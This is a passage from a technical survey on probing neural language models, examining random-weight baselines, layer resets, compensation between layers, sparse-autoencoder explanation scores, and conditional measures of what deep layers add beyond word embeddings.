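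A probe with plenty of training data would do better than the example implies, because the noise is a fixed function of the incoming vectors and a new probe can learn to read directions in which the noise is weak. The size of the noise also depends on the scale of the random weights.

Evidence from trained networks is consistent with this. In Zhang and colleagues' ResNets, the blocks that were robust to re-initialization were also robust to re-randomization, unlike the final layer, which has no bypass. They suggest that the signal on the residual connection dominates what the block adds. Random blocks can still increase error. In the table above, ResNet50's error on CIFAR-10 is 9.23% without the blocks and 11.74% with random ones.

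In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) saw a similar effect in DistilBERT after training it to find names of people and places. They shuffled the weights of one layer at a time and tested the model without retraining it. The same kind of shuffle had reduced their small image networks to chance accuracy, but DistilBERT still performed reasonably well, which they attribute to its residual connections. Shuffling early layers hurt performance more than shuffling late ones. When the shuffle kept the sign of every weight, it had almost no effect in the late layers.

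BERT normalizes the sum of each sublayer's output and its skip connection, so the signal carried by the skip connection is normalized too. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that resetting a layer's normalization parameters therefore changes this signal as well. Their results did not improve when they kept the trained parameters instead.

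### Resetting BERT's layers before further training

In their main experiment, Tamkin and colleagues gave some of BERT's 12 layers new random weights, kept its word embeddings, and then trained the whole model on a new task (fine-tuning) instead of only refitting a probe. They call replacing the weights "reinitialization", but in Zhang and colleagues' terms it is re-randomization. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of a film-review sentence (SST-2), whether a text answers a question (QNLI) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

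In one set of runs, Tamkin and colleagues reset every layer of BERT after layer *k*, for each *k* from 0 to 12, and fine-tuned on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples (CoLA is too small for 50,000). For comparison, they trained linear probes on each layer of the intact, frozen BERT. The probes were near chance on the first six layers for all three tasks. Yet with plenty of data, fine-tuning gave far better results when they kept those early layers and reset the others than when they reset everything, so probe accuracy by layer was a poor guide to where the pretrained weights helped.

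The two measures agreed more closely at 500 examples. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on little data can't change the model much and so behaves like a probe, while fine-tuning on a large data set lets the model relearn what its middle and later layers had contained.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the near-chance probes. They may have been weak, since the sentiment probe in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* beat chance even on a fully random BERT. More fundamentally, an early layer can compute something that later layers use before the answer itself is readable. Suppose layer 2 marks "yesterday" as a time word and layer 6 copies the tense to "read". A probe on the vector for "read" after layer 2 would find nothing, but resetting layer 2 would still lower the score of a probe at layer 8. The reset would therefore detect layer 2's contribution, which comparing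 probes on successive layers of an intact model would assign to layer 6.

Tamkin and colleagues also reset blocks of three consecutive layers and fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. For QNLI, nearly all the benefit of pretraining was in the first four layers. Sentiment suffered most when the middle layers were reset, and the effects on CoLA were spread more evenly. Resetting a single layer had little effect on any task, except for the first layer on CoLA. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that neighboring layers may hold redundant information, or that the trained layers on either side may guide the reset layer as it relearns. Only the first explanation could apply to a probing experiment, since a frozen layer can't relearn.

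BERT did little better on average than a randomly initialized network when all its layers were shuffled before fine-tuning, so the layers' contribution depends on their order. *Transformer Layers as Painters* reports more tolerance in frozen models, which can still handle some kinds of problems when layers are skipped or reordered. It also reports that the middle layers resemble each other while the lowest and final ones differ, so the tolerance may depend on which layers are moved.

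*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that resetting BERT's top layers before fine-tuning on small data sets even improved the results, and suggests that those layers had become too specialized for the pretraining task. A layer that can be reset without hurting performance may therefore have learned a great deal that is irrelevant to the property under study.

### When other layers compensate

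A small drop after a reset can also mean that other layers make up for the one that was reset. Suppose layers 5 and 7 both copy tense from "yesterday" to "read". Resetting layer 5 lowers the accuracy of a probe after layer 5, but it may not affect a probe after layer 8, because the vector for "yesterday" is still intact enough for layer 7 to use. Resetting only layer 7 would also have little effect on the probe after layer 8. Each layer would look unimportant, even though resetting both would remove the tense from the vector for "read".

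Fitting new probes at every layer above the reset would distinguish a redundant layer from an unimportant one. If accuracy falls directly after the reset and recovers later, other layers compensate. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports measurements of this kind for models that make predictions from tabular data. Skipping a layer lowered performance, which then recovered over the following layers. In one model, TabPFN 2.5, performance typically did not recover after changes to the early layers.

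In language models, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a similar response in which disabling one attention layer makes another compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts. Part of the effect may come from normalization, because removing one component's output changes the length of the vector and normalization then rescales what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling restores around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average, but describes self-repair as noisy. A reset layer adds its own random output, so the rescaling could just as easily weaken the remaining signal.

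In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the mechanism behind compensation already operates in an undamaged model. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict, and many others pushed against the verdict in proportion to the signal from these main neurons. As the researchers weakened and then reversed that signal, one opposing neuron in Gemma went from lowering the margin for the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. The response was approximately linear in 68 of the 81 components they examined. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

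On this account, resetting a layer removes both its contribution and the opposition that contribution triggers, so the output changes less than the size of the contribution would suggest. The finding covers small, controlled changes, and the linear relationship holds only up to a full reversal of the signal. A layer with random weights may push the vectors well beyond that range. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token, even when nobody interferes with the model.

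These studies measure compensation in the model's output, which may not carry over to a probe's score. If a neuron stops pushing against the model's prediction, the output changes, but no vector gains information about tense. A probe's score recovers only if a later layer derives the property again from clues that survived the reset.

### Few resets in current language models, and no refitted probes

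No published study appears to reset single layers of a language model and fit new probes above them. Recent work disables or randomizes single layers but measures perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Lower values are better.

Results differ on which layers matter most. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), deleting the first layer did serious damage, while deleting any other barely changed perplexity. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026), disabling the first layer (layer 0) of SmolLM2-135M, a small 30-layer model, made no difference. Disabling layer 11 raised perplexity by 63,419%, and disabling layer 17 lowered it by 0.6%. In *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026), putting random values in one part of layer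 1 raised a Llama model's perplexity to 2,260. Early layers were usually the most fragile, but the highest perplexity, 665,943, came from scrambling the order of the values in a late layer of SmolLM2.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) describes resetting one whole component of SmolLM2-1.7B at a time (all the layers, the input embeddings or the output matrix) and measuring how much text the model could compress. Resetting the output matrix reduced that amount most, but it would not affect a probe on the layers below.

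*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of image models, comes closest to a reset with new probes. It compares pretrained layers with random ones by how well a probe can reconstruct the input. For ResNet50, the average difference was only −0.003. Copying single properties of the pretrained weights into the random network showed that opposing effects had nearly cancelled out. Some properties raised the score by up to 0.035, and others lowered it by about 0.02. A pretrained layer can therefore differ greatly from a random one and still get nearly the same probe score.

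Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested models that had to track a running state, such as how many brackets are open. Jiang removed the direction that a linear probe used, instead of resetting layers, and trained a second probe on what was left of the vectors. On the bracket task, the model lost close to a third of its accuracy, but the second probe was as accurate as the first (100%), so the vectors also held the information in other directions.

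Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy as a result, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions. In every pretrained model, the probe scored highest several layers above the layer where removing its direction did the most damage.

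## How should the random parts be generated?

A code such as TTR specifies which part of a model is random but not how the experimenter produced the random values. Researchers use at least five methods, which lead to different baselines.

| Baseline | How the experimenter produces it | What it shares with the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Load the checkpoint saved just before training began | The architecture and the exact starting values |
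| Fresh draw | Draw new weights from the distribution used at the start of training | The architecture and the starting scale of the weights |
| Matched Gaussian | Draw each matrix from a normal distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance | The architecture and the trained scale of the weights |
| Orthonormal | Use random matrices that only rotate or reflect vectors | The architecture |
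| Unrelated vectors | Replace the vectors with noise that doesn't depend on the text | The number of dimensions and sometimes the variance |

### Starting values, matched values and rotations

Step 0 weights and a fresh random draw can give different results, even though both come from the same distribution. In Zhang and colleagues' simplest image network, resetting the later layers to their saved starting values did little harm, while replacing them with new draws reduced accuracy to chance.

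Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that starting values also matter in language models. They gave untrained transformers sequences of random tokens and recorded which token each model predicted next. One GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token for 10.2% of 1,024-token sequences, although its vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. When the starting values were drawn with a different random seed, the same architecture favored another token, which it predicted for 6.35% of sequences. Li and colleagues trace the preference to the feed-forward layers, whose activation function treats positive and negative inputs differently. This asymmetry pushes all the vectors toward one direction, which depends on the seed, and attention strengthens the effect by averaging the vectors in a sequence.

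The bias persists through training, and Li and colleagues use it to tell apart models that differ only in their seed. A model at step 0 is therefore not independent of the trained model. Comparing the two leaves out whatever the model inherited from its starting values, which a comparison with a new random initialization would include. The choice probably matters little for a linear probe, which can ignore a direction that all the vectors share. The bias was also barely present in a small LLaMA-2-style model, whose most frequent token came up in at most 0.09% of sequences.

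A matched Gaussian keeps the overall scale of each trained matrix but none of its patterns. If a trained matrix has *N* entries with mean *m* and variance *s*², its squared entries add up to *N*(*m*² + *s*²), and a draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has the same expected total. Weights can grow or shrink considerably in training, so a matched Gaussian may differ from step 0 as much as from the trained model. Comparing the trained model with step 0 measures everything that training changed, including scale, while comparing it with a matched Gaussian measures only the arrangement of the weights.

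Orthonormal matrices, like those in Tenney and colleagues' random-layer ELMo, discard no information. A square Gaussian matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others almost to zero. A probe with unlimited data could undo this, but one trained on a few thousand examples may miss the information in the shrunken directions. Orthonormal weights therefore make the random model a stronger baseline.

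### Trained and random models with similar scores

The most direct comparison of several random baselines uses sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's vector from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one concept a person can understand. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder trains without labels and is not given a property to predict.

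In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder took the vectors after one layer as input and could use 32 latents per vector. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of when the latent is active. Using only that explanation, the Llama model then judged whether the tokens marked in various passages activate the latent. The score is the AUC of these judgments, so guessing gets 0.5.

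Heap and colleagues repeated this for five variants of each model. In the codes below, the middle letter is always T because Pythia's rotary position encoding has no learned weights. The last column shows token entropy, which measures how many different tokens a latent responds to.

| Variant | Code | Explanation score | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | TTT | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
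| Layers redrawn with matched mean and variance | TTR | Similar to trained | Low |
| Layers and embeddings redrawn with matched mean and variance | RTR | Similar to trained | Low |
| Step 0 | RTR | Similar to trained | Low |
| Trained layers, with embeddings replaced by new noise at every token | RTT | Near chance | High in every layer |

Explanation scores for the models with random weights were much closer to the trained model's scores than to the noise variant's. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference between trained and random ones. Training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

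The matched random models also resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, most clearly in the total activation of the latents in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the matched models preserve the size of the trained weights, which affects how quickly the vectors grow from layer to layer. An experimenter who used only step 0 would have found a wider gap and might have attributed all of it to what the model learned about language, although part of it came from the scale of the weights.

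A latent can get a high explanation score without representing anything abstract. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with trained embeddings and random layers, one latent in layer 24 was active on the word "tasks" in texts about online rewards and about mitochondria. When the embeddings were random too, a latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such latents are easy to explain because they track a single token. They can occur in random layers because each token enters the model as the same vector every time and remains recognizable in later layers.

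Token entropy can reveal this. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the share *p*_t of its total activation that fell on each token *t* in the texts that activated it most, and then the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*_t log₂ *p*_t.

With base-2 logarithms (the paper doesn't specify a base), a latent that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features, but not in the random models.

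The noise variant had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. Its latents responded to many unrelated tokens, so their explanations failed. In the random models, latents with higher entropy also tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and good explanations, meaning that they responded to many different tokens with something in common. Heap and colleagues describe entropy as a preliminary stand-in for abstractness.

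The noise variant in Heap and colleagues' comparison differs from the trained model in two ways, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The noise carries no information about the text, and its variance is 1 whatever the scale of the original embeddings. The noise variant is also the only one of the four alternatives that keeps the trained layers. Heap and colleagues did not include the usual random-embedding model, which keeps the trained layers and gives each token a fixed random vector. That model would show whether the low score comes from losing the identity of the tokens or from giving the layers unfamiliar input.

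Researchers can also randomize the autoencoder and leave the language model unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random initial weights. Like Hewitt and Liang's control task, this comparison tests the analysis tool rather than the language model.

### One random vector per word, or a new one each time

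Heap and colleagues' results depend on whether a token gets the same random vector each time it occurs. If each word has a fixed random vector, a probe can memorize labels, as Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech probe did. If each occurrence gets a new random vector, the test vectors are unrelated to the training vectors, so no probe can do better than guessing from label frequencies.

With redrawn vectors, the experimenter therefore knows in advance what score to expect. A higher score would reveal an error in the experiment, such as test examples that leaked into the training data. The expected score shows only that the probe can't succeed without any information about the input. It doesn't rule out that the probe simply recognizes words.

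Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, used the weaker control. They labeled 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as character, time, space, causality or "others", and trained a linear probe on BERT's final layer. It reached 94% accuracy. They also trained the same kind of probe on random vectors with the same standard deviation as BERT's (0.5355), drawing a new vector for every labeled token, and it reached 47%. They conclude that BERT's vectors contain meaningful information about narrative.

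The 47-point gap is a poor measure of that information because the control does much worse than always answering "others", which would be right 70.1% of the time. The control probably does so badly because Bei and colleagues weighted the classes to make up for their unequal sizes. In training, a mistake on a causality token counted about 150 times as much as a mistake on "others", which pushes a probe without useful information towards guessing the rare labels. BERT's lead over always answering "others" is 24 points.

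Much of that lead could also come from recognizing words. Pronouns and proper nouns make up 79% of the character tokens, and a probe with one fixed random vector per word could learn that "he" usually refers to a character. The 25 causality tokens include only seven different words, and 11 of the tokens are "for". Bei and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be learning specific words in this class, and propose a baseline that uses only parts of speech. The fixed-vector probe would be a more direct test. It could not tell when a word like "for" is labeled causality and when it is not, so any probe that succeeds on such words must be using context.

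Matching the variance doesn't make the noise much more like BERT's vectors. The direction with the most variation accounts for 7.2% of the total variance in BERT's vectors for the narrative tokens, but would account for well under 1% in random vectors with equal variance in all 768 dimensions.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used a control with the same weakness on current models. They trained linear probes on seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to detect whether a short text involves ambition, investigation, democracy or envy. In the control, they trained the probes on the model's vectors for random tokens and tested them on real text. Accuracy fell to chance, around 50%, in every layer of every model. They take this as evidence that the probe depends on information in the model's vectors.

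That conclusion is right, but the information may come from the words alone. When Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the layer-0 embeddings of each text in Llama-3-8B, a probe detected ambition with 87% accuracy, compared with 91% to 92% for probes on the middle and last layers. The random-token control could not detect this, because it removes both the words and everything the layers compute from them.

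Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024) used the stronger control in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*. They studied BART, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, after training it to turn lists of facts into sentences. BART sometimes leaves out a person or place from the list. They trained a probe to predict whether one of these entities would be missing from the sentence, using the encoder's vectors for the facts and for that entity. They then gave the encoder random weights and trained the probe again, with five different seeds.

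| Encoder | Balanced accuracy | F1 for omitted entities |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Random, mean of five seeds | 0.49 (SD 0.02) | 0.31 (SD 0.13) |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on omitted entities and the accuracy on mentioned ones, so guessing gets 0.5 however rare omissions are. A random encoder still gives each input token a consistent vector, and the probe could have used those vectors to memorize which entities BART tends to omit. Because the probe's accuracy on the random encoder was at chance, Faille and colleagues conclude that the trained encoder's score does not come from word identity alone.

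The data set made this kind of memorization difficult, since the test set includes omitted entities that don't appear in training. The random encoder might have done better on a data set with more repetition. A further test addresses this by using entities that are omitted from one sentence and mentioned in another, so recognizing the entity isn't enough to get the answer. On these, the probe on the trained encoder still had a balanced accuracy of 0.74.

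### Where trained and random parts meet

A random-layer model combines embeddings of one scale with weights of another. Many transformers normalize each layer's input, so the size of what a random layer adds depends on its weights and not on the size of the embedding. If twelve random layers each add an independent term 29% as large as the embedding, the terms together are about as large as the embedding, since √12 × 0.29 is about 1. If each term were twice as large, the embedding would account for only a fifth of the total variance. A probe's score on this model, and therefore the apparent contribution of the trained layers, can depend on the scale the experimenter chose for the random weights.

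*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* shows how much this number affects the vectors. Its 156 random-layer runs use weights with standard deviations from 0.005 to 1. For 96 long documents, the paper compares the distance between the documents' average vectors with the variation within each document, and measures the number of directions in which the vectors within a document vary. In 58 runs, mostly with small weights, the vectors within each document collapsed, becoming very similar to one another. In 90, mostly with large weights, the vectors turned into noise, and the documents became hard to tell apart. Only 8 runs were mainly in the region between these extremes, where all eight trained models are.

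The standard deviation of the weights at which collapse gives way to noise depends on the normalization layers, which rescale each dimension by a learned factor called a gain. Gains normally start at 1, and with that setting the switch happened between 0.014 and 0.04, a range that includes the common default of 0.02. When the gains were also drawn at random, it happened between 0.17 and 0.3. Two experiments that both draw weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 could therefore produce very different vectors if they set the gains differently, and their papers may not mention how they set them.

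The paper doesn't train grammar probes on these vectors, so it doesn't measure how much the difference affects accuracy. Both extremes should make probing harder, though. In a collapsed model, the words of a sentence have nearly the same vector, and in a noisy one, the useful signal is weak compared with the random terms.

Step 0 doesn't always look untrained on these measures, either. In Pythia-1.4B at step 0, 89% of the vectors measured in the later layers fell in the same region as those of trained models. The paper attributes this to chance, since the vectors were still drifting from layer to layer and happened to be passing through that region. Heap and colleagues found that step 0 was less similar to the trained model than matched random weights were, but they measured other properties. Which random baseline is closest to a trained model depends partly on the measure.

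The effect of the gains also appears in predictions of brain activity. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) fitted linear regressions from GPT-2's vectors to brain scans of people reading sentences, a form of probing with a measured quantity as the target. They tested two untrained versions of the model. One had the standard starting weights from the Hugging Face library and predicted the scans well above chance. The other had all its weights, including those of the normalization layers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and its predictions were close to useless. Gains of that size shrink the input to each layer about fiftyfold. Both versions have the same architecture and neither had seen any text, so whether "the architecture alone" predicts brain activity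 depends on how the random weights are drawn.

When Gavrikov and colleagues randomized layers of their image models, they kept the trained normalization layers so that the signal would not grow or fade as it passed through the network. They drew the new weights from the distribution that each model's own training recipe had used. But normalization gains are themselves learned and can strengthen the dimensions that training made important, so a "random" layer with trained gains retains a little of what the model learned. Because there are so few normalization parameters, an experimenter can run the test with and without the trained values and report both scores.

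### How many random models to run

A random baseline is one sample from a distribution of possible models, so a single run may be unusual. Across Faille and colleagues' five seeds, the random encoder's balanced accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.02, but its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.13. A single run could easily have had an F1 of 0.18 or 0.44, which would have made the trained encoder's lead 0.51 or 0.25.

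The two measures probably behave so differently because F1 depends on how often the probe guesses "omitted", even if its guesses are random. Suppose a quarter of the entities are omitted. A probe that labels a random 10% of entities as omitted has a precision of 25% and a recall of 10%, for an F1 of 0.14. If it labels a random half of them, its F1 is 0.33. Its balanced accuracy is 0.5 in both cases. A random baseline is more stable if the score doesn't rise when the probe guesses "omitted" more often.

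The number of seeds needed depends on the gap between the trained and random models. If the trained model were no different from the random ones, it would still score highest among six models one time in six, so beating five random models is weak evidence by itself. Beating 19 would happen by chance one time in 20, and beating 99 one time in 100. Fewer runs are enough when the spread is known to be small. The trained BART encoder's balanced accuracy is 14 standard deviations above the random average, which can be interpreted without 99 seeds, but its F1 is only about three standard deviations above.

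Many studies run too few seeds for the claims they make. Bei and colleagues used one seed. Heap and colleagues ran five for Pythia-70M but not for the larger models, where the trained and random scores were closest. Gavrikov and colleagues averaged over three, although their measurements for some layers varied widely between seeds.

The probe's seed and the random model's seed also need to vary separately. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained five probes with different seeds on each layer and averaged them, which captures variation in probe training. When the model is random, repeating only the probe's training would give five similar scores from one draw of the weights and make the baseline look more certain than it is.

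## How much do the layers add to what the embeddings already hold?

All the experiments so far changed part of the model, so their results depend on how the researchers drew the random values and on whether the remaining parts could still work. Researchers can make a simpler comparison on an intact model by subtracting the score of a lexical baseline, like those of Tenney and colleagues, from the score of a probe on a deep layer of the same model.

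In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026), a probe on the embedding layer sorts words into three levels of emphasis with 62.9% accuracy, about the same as a lexical baseline that gives each word its most common level (62.0%). Any further accuracy from a probe on a deeper layer must come from context. But the comparison can't show whether the layers had to learn to supply this context, because layers with random weights supply some too, as they did in ELMo.

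### Equal scores with different mistakes

Subtracting one accuracy from another also hides which words each probe gets right. Let *a* be the percentage of words that only the deep-layer probe gets right, and *b* the percentage that only the embedding probe gets right. The difference between their accuracies is *a* − *b*, so a difference of zero may mean that the layer added nothing, or that it added as much as it lost.

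Suppose two linear probes label ten verbs as past or present. A positive score means past and a negative one means present.

| Verbs | Correct tense | Embedding probe | Deep-layer probe | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked, betrayed, helped | Past | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| sings, goes, writes | Present | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| knelt, wove | Past | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| read, put | Past | −1 | +2 | +1 |

The embedding probe and the deep-layer probe each get eight of the ten verbs right, so subtracting one accuracy from the other gives zero. The embeddings of "read" and "put" don't show the tense, and the embedding probe leans toward the present because it is more common for these verbs. The deep layer encodes the tense from words like "yesterday", but it no longer represents rare forms such as "knelt" clearly enough for its probe. A probe that reads both vectors can add the two scores and get all ten verbs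 right. The deep layer therefore adds 20 percentage points to the accuracy available from the embeddings alone.

Subtracting the embeddings' probe accuracy from a layer's can give a negative number even when the layer is useful. In RoBERTa, a linear probe on the embeddings tags 90.8% of words with the right part of speech. A probe on a layer that represented only the tags of the other 9.2% would have much lower accuracy, although that layer would hold exactly the information the embeddings lack.

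### Giving the probe both vectors

Hewitt and colleagues developed conditional probing to measure what a layer adds in this sense. They build on a theory from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which defines information relative to the predictors that are allowed to use it. Call the set of allowed predictors V. In probing, V might be all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains about a label *Y* after seeing a vector *R* is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach:

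H_V(*Y* | *R*) = min over *f* in V of the average of −log₂ *f*[*R*](*Y*),

where *f*[*R*](*Y*) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label. A predictor that gives it 50% loses 1 bit, and one that gives it 25% loses 2 bits. The usable information in *R* about *Y* is the reduction in this loss compared with predicting without *R*:

I_V(*R* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *R*).

Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to several inputs. If *B* is the word's input embedding, the information that *R* adds to *B* is

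I_V(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = H_V(*Y* | *B*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*).

The definition requires that predictors in V can ignore an input, so that adding a vector never makes the best prediction worse. A linear classifier can ignore a vector by setting its weights to zero. A network whose first layer is frozen at random values doesn't qualify, because that layer mixes *B* and *R* before any trained weight can separate them.

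Hewitt and colleagues estimate the conditional information by training two probes on the same labeled words. One reads the embedding and the deep-layer vector joined end to end, a total of 1,536 numbers for RoBERTa. The other reads the embedding followed by 768 zeros. The conditional gain is the loss of the embedding-only probe minus the loss of the joint probe. The plain comparison instead subtracts the loss of a probe that reads only the deep layer.

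The table gives both gains for RoBERTa in bits, calculated from the linear probe losses that Hewitt and colleagues report. The best layer is the one with the largest gain, and it is between layers 4 and 8 in every case.

| Property | Plain gain, best layer | Plain gain, layer 12 | Conditional gain, best layer | Conditional gain, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.228 | 0.220 |
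| Dependency label | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.875 | 0.786 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.192 | 0.080 |

RoBERTa's top layer, layer 12, has lost 20% of the part-of-speech gain by the plain comparison but only 4% by the conditional one. A probe on this layer alone gets 96.9% of tags right, and adding the embedding raises that to 97.5%, close to the best score at any layer (97.7%). ELMo shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Its plain gain falls from 0.20 bits at the first LSTM layer to 0.16 at the second, while its conditional gain falls from 0.22 to 0.20.

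The conditional gain minus the plain gain is H_V(*Y* | *R*) − H_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*), which is what the embedding adds to the deep layer. For part of speech, this difference grows from 0.008 bits at layer 4 to 0.045 at layer 12. So part-of-speech information that depends on context stays readable almost to the top of RoBERTa, and the information that fades is mostly what the word's own embedding provides. The gain for sentiment, by contrast, falls by more than half under either measure, so the top layers make context-dependent sentiment harder for a linear probe to read.

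### How much there is to gain

A layer's conditional gain can't exceed the loss of a probe trained on the embeddings alone. For the linear probe on RoBERTa, that loss is 0.336 bits per word for part of speech and 1.468 bits for dependency labels. The larger gain for dependency labels in the table therefore doesn't mean that the layers remove a larger share of that loss.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows how a drop in conditional gain can be mistaken for a decline in what a model contributes. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a model has to infer how much their true effects differ, which the input doesn't state. Garg measured how much the model's vectors improved a probe that already had each study's sampling variance. On new data with more sampling noise, this conditional gain fell from 0.58 to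 0.31 in *R*², the share of variation explained. The most that a linear probe could gain from the complete input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the vectors supplied about 95% of the possible gain in both cases. By the same reasoning, a layer may have a smaller conditional gain on one corpus than on another only because the first has fewer ambiguous words.

The gain also depends on the baseline researchers condition on. An input embedding describes one token, while simple clues may be spread over a whole text. Garg reexamined published probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the vectors of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversations' text scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model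 represents them.

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) trained probes to decide which of 34 classes a word belongs to in a sentence, such as whether "Apple" is an organization or a food. Their baseline includes context by averaging the input embeddings of all the word pieces in the sentence. BERT's first transformer layer scored slightly below this baseline, and its top layer scored 16 F1 points above it. Most of the improvement came in the early layers, including 4 points between the first and second, and the top two layers added very little. Comparing the layers with this baseline measures what attention adds beyond pooling the words of a sentence, which a comparison with the word's own embedding would not.

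### Can a layer add information at all?

A more basic objection is that the layers have nothing to add. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that probing should estimate mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another when there is no limit on the predictor. BERT computes its vectors *R* from the sentence *S* alone. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, *R* can't contain more information about a label *T* than *S* does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one can in principle also work back from *R* to *S*, so *R* can't contain less information either:

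I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; *R*) ≥ I(*T*; *S*).

The two quantities must be equal, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself.

The argument also applies to the gain over the embeddings. With a perfect probe, that gain is how much the sentence reveals about the label beyond what the word reveals. This depends only on the language, so it would be the same for every layer and every model that keeps sentences distinct. The gaps between the model with random layers and the fully trained one in the earlier experiments would all be zero.

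Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two vectors coincide, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers. With probability 1, different prompts give different vectors at the last token, both with random starting weights and after any finite number of training steps. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. Their algorithm also recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tested from GPT-2's vectors at every position in one layer. A failed probe on such a model therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

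Mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information about its subject as the original text, but a reader without the key can't use that information until the message is decrypted. Hewitt and colleagues add that a function assigning a unique whole number to every sentence would match BERT in mutual information, but a linear probe could do almost nothing with the numbers. Computation can increase usable information, so a layer can add some even though it receives no information beyond the sentence.

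In Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments, real probes fell short of the perfect one in their theorem. They searched for the best neural probe for multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with a probe on fastText, a set of static word vectors. BERT's estimated gain on part of speech was negative in six of the languages, and lowest in Turkish, at −4.2% of the total uncertainty about the tag. A true gain can't be negative, and they attribute the result to probes that learned too little from finite data. The gain also depended on the static baseline. In Finnish, it was −2.0% over fastText but 17.1% over vectors that identify each word and contain no information about its spelling or use. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and call for a rigorous definition of ease.

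Usable information defines what the layers add only relative to a chosen probe, so a claim that "the layers add 0.22 bits" is incomplete unless it names the probe. Pimentel and colleagues point out that counting a probe's layers is a poor way to measure its simplicity, since a network with one hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is wide enough. As the set of allowed probes V grows to include every possible predictor, usable information becomes mutual information and the layers' contribution disappears. A linear probe is a reasonable choice because a transformer's attention layers also multiply their input by matrices, so they can easily use whatever a linear probe finds.

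### Word identity in deep layers

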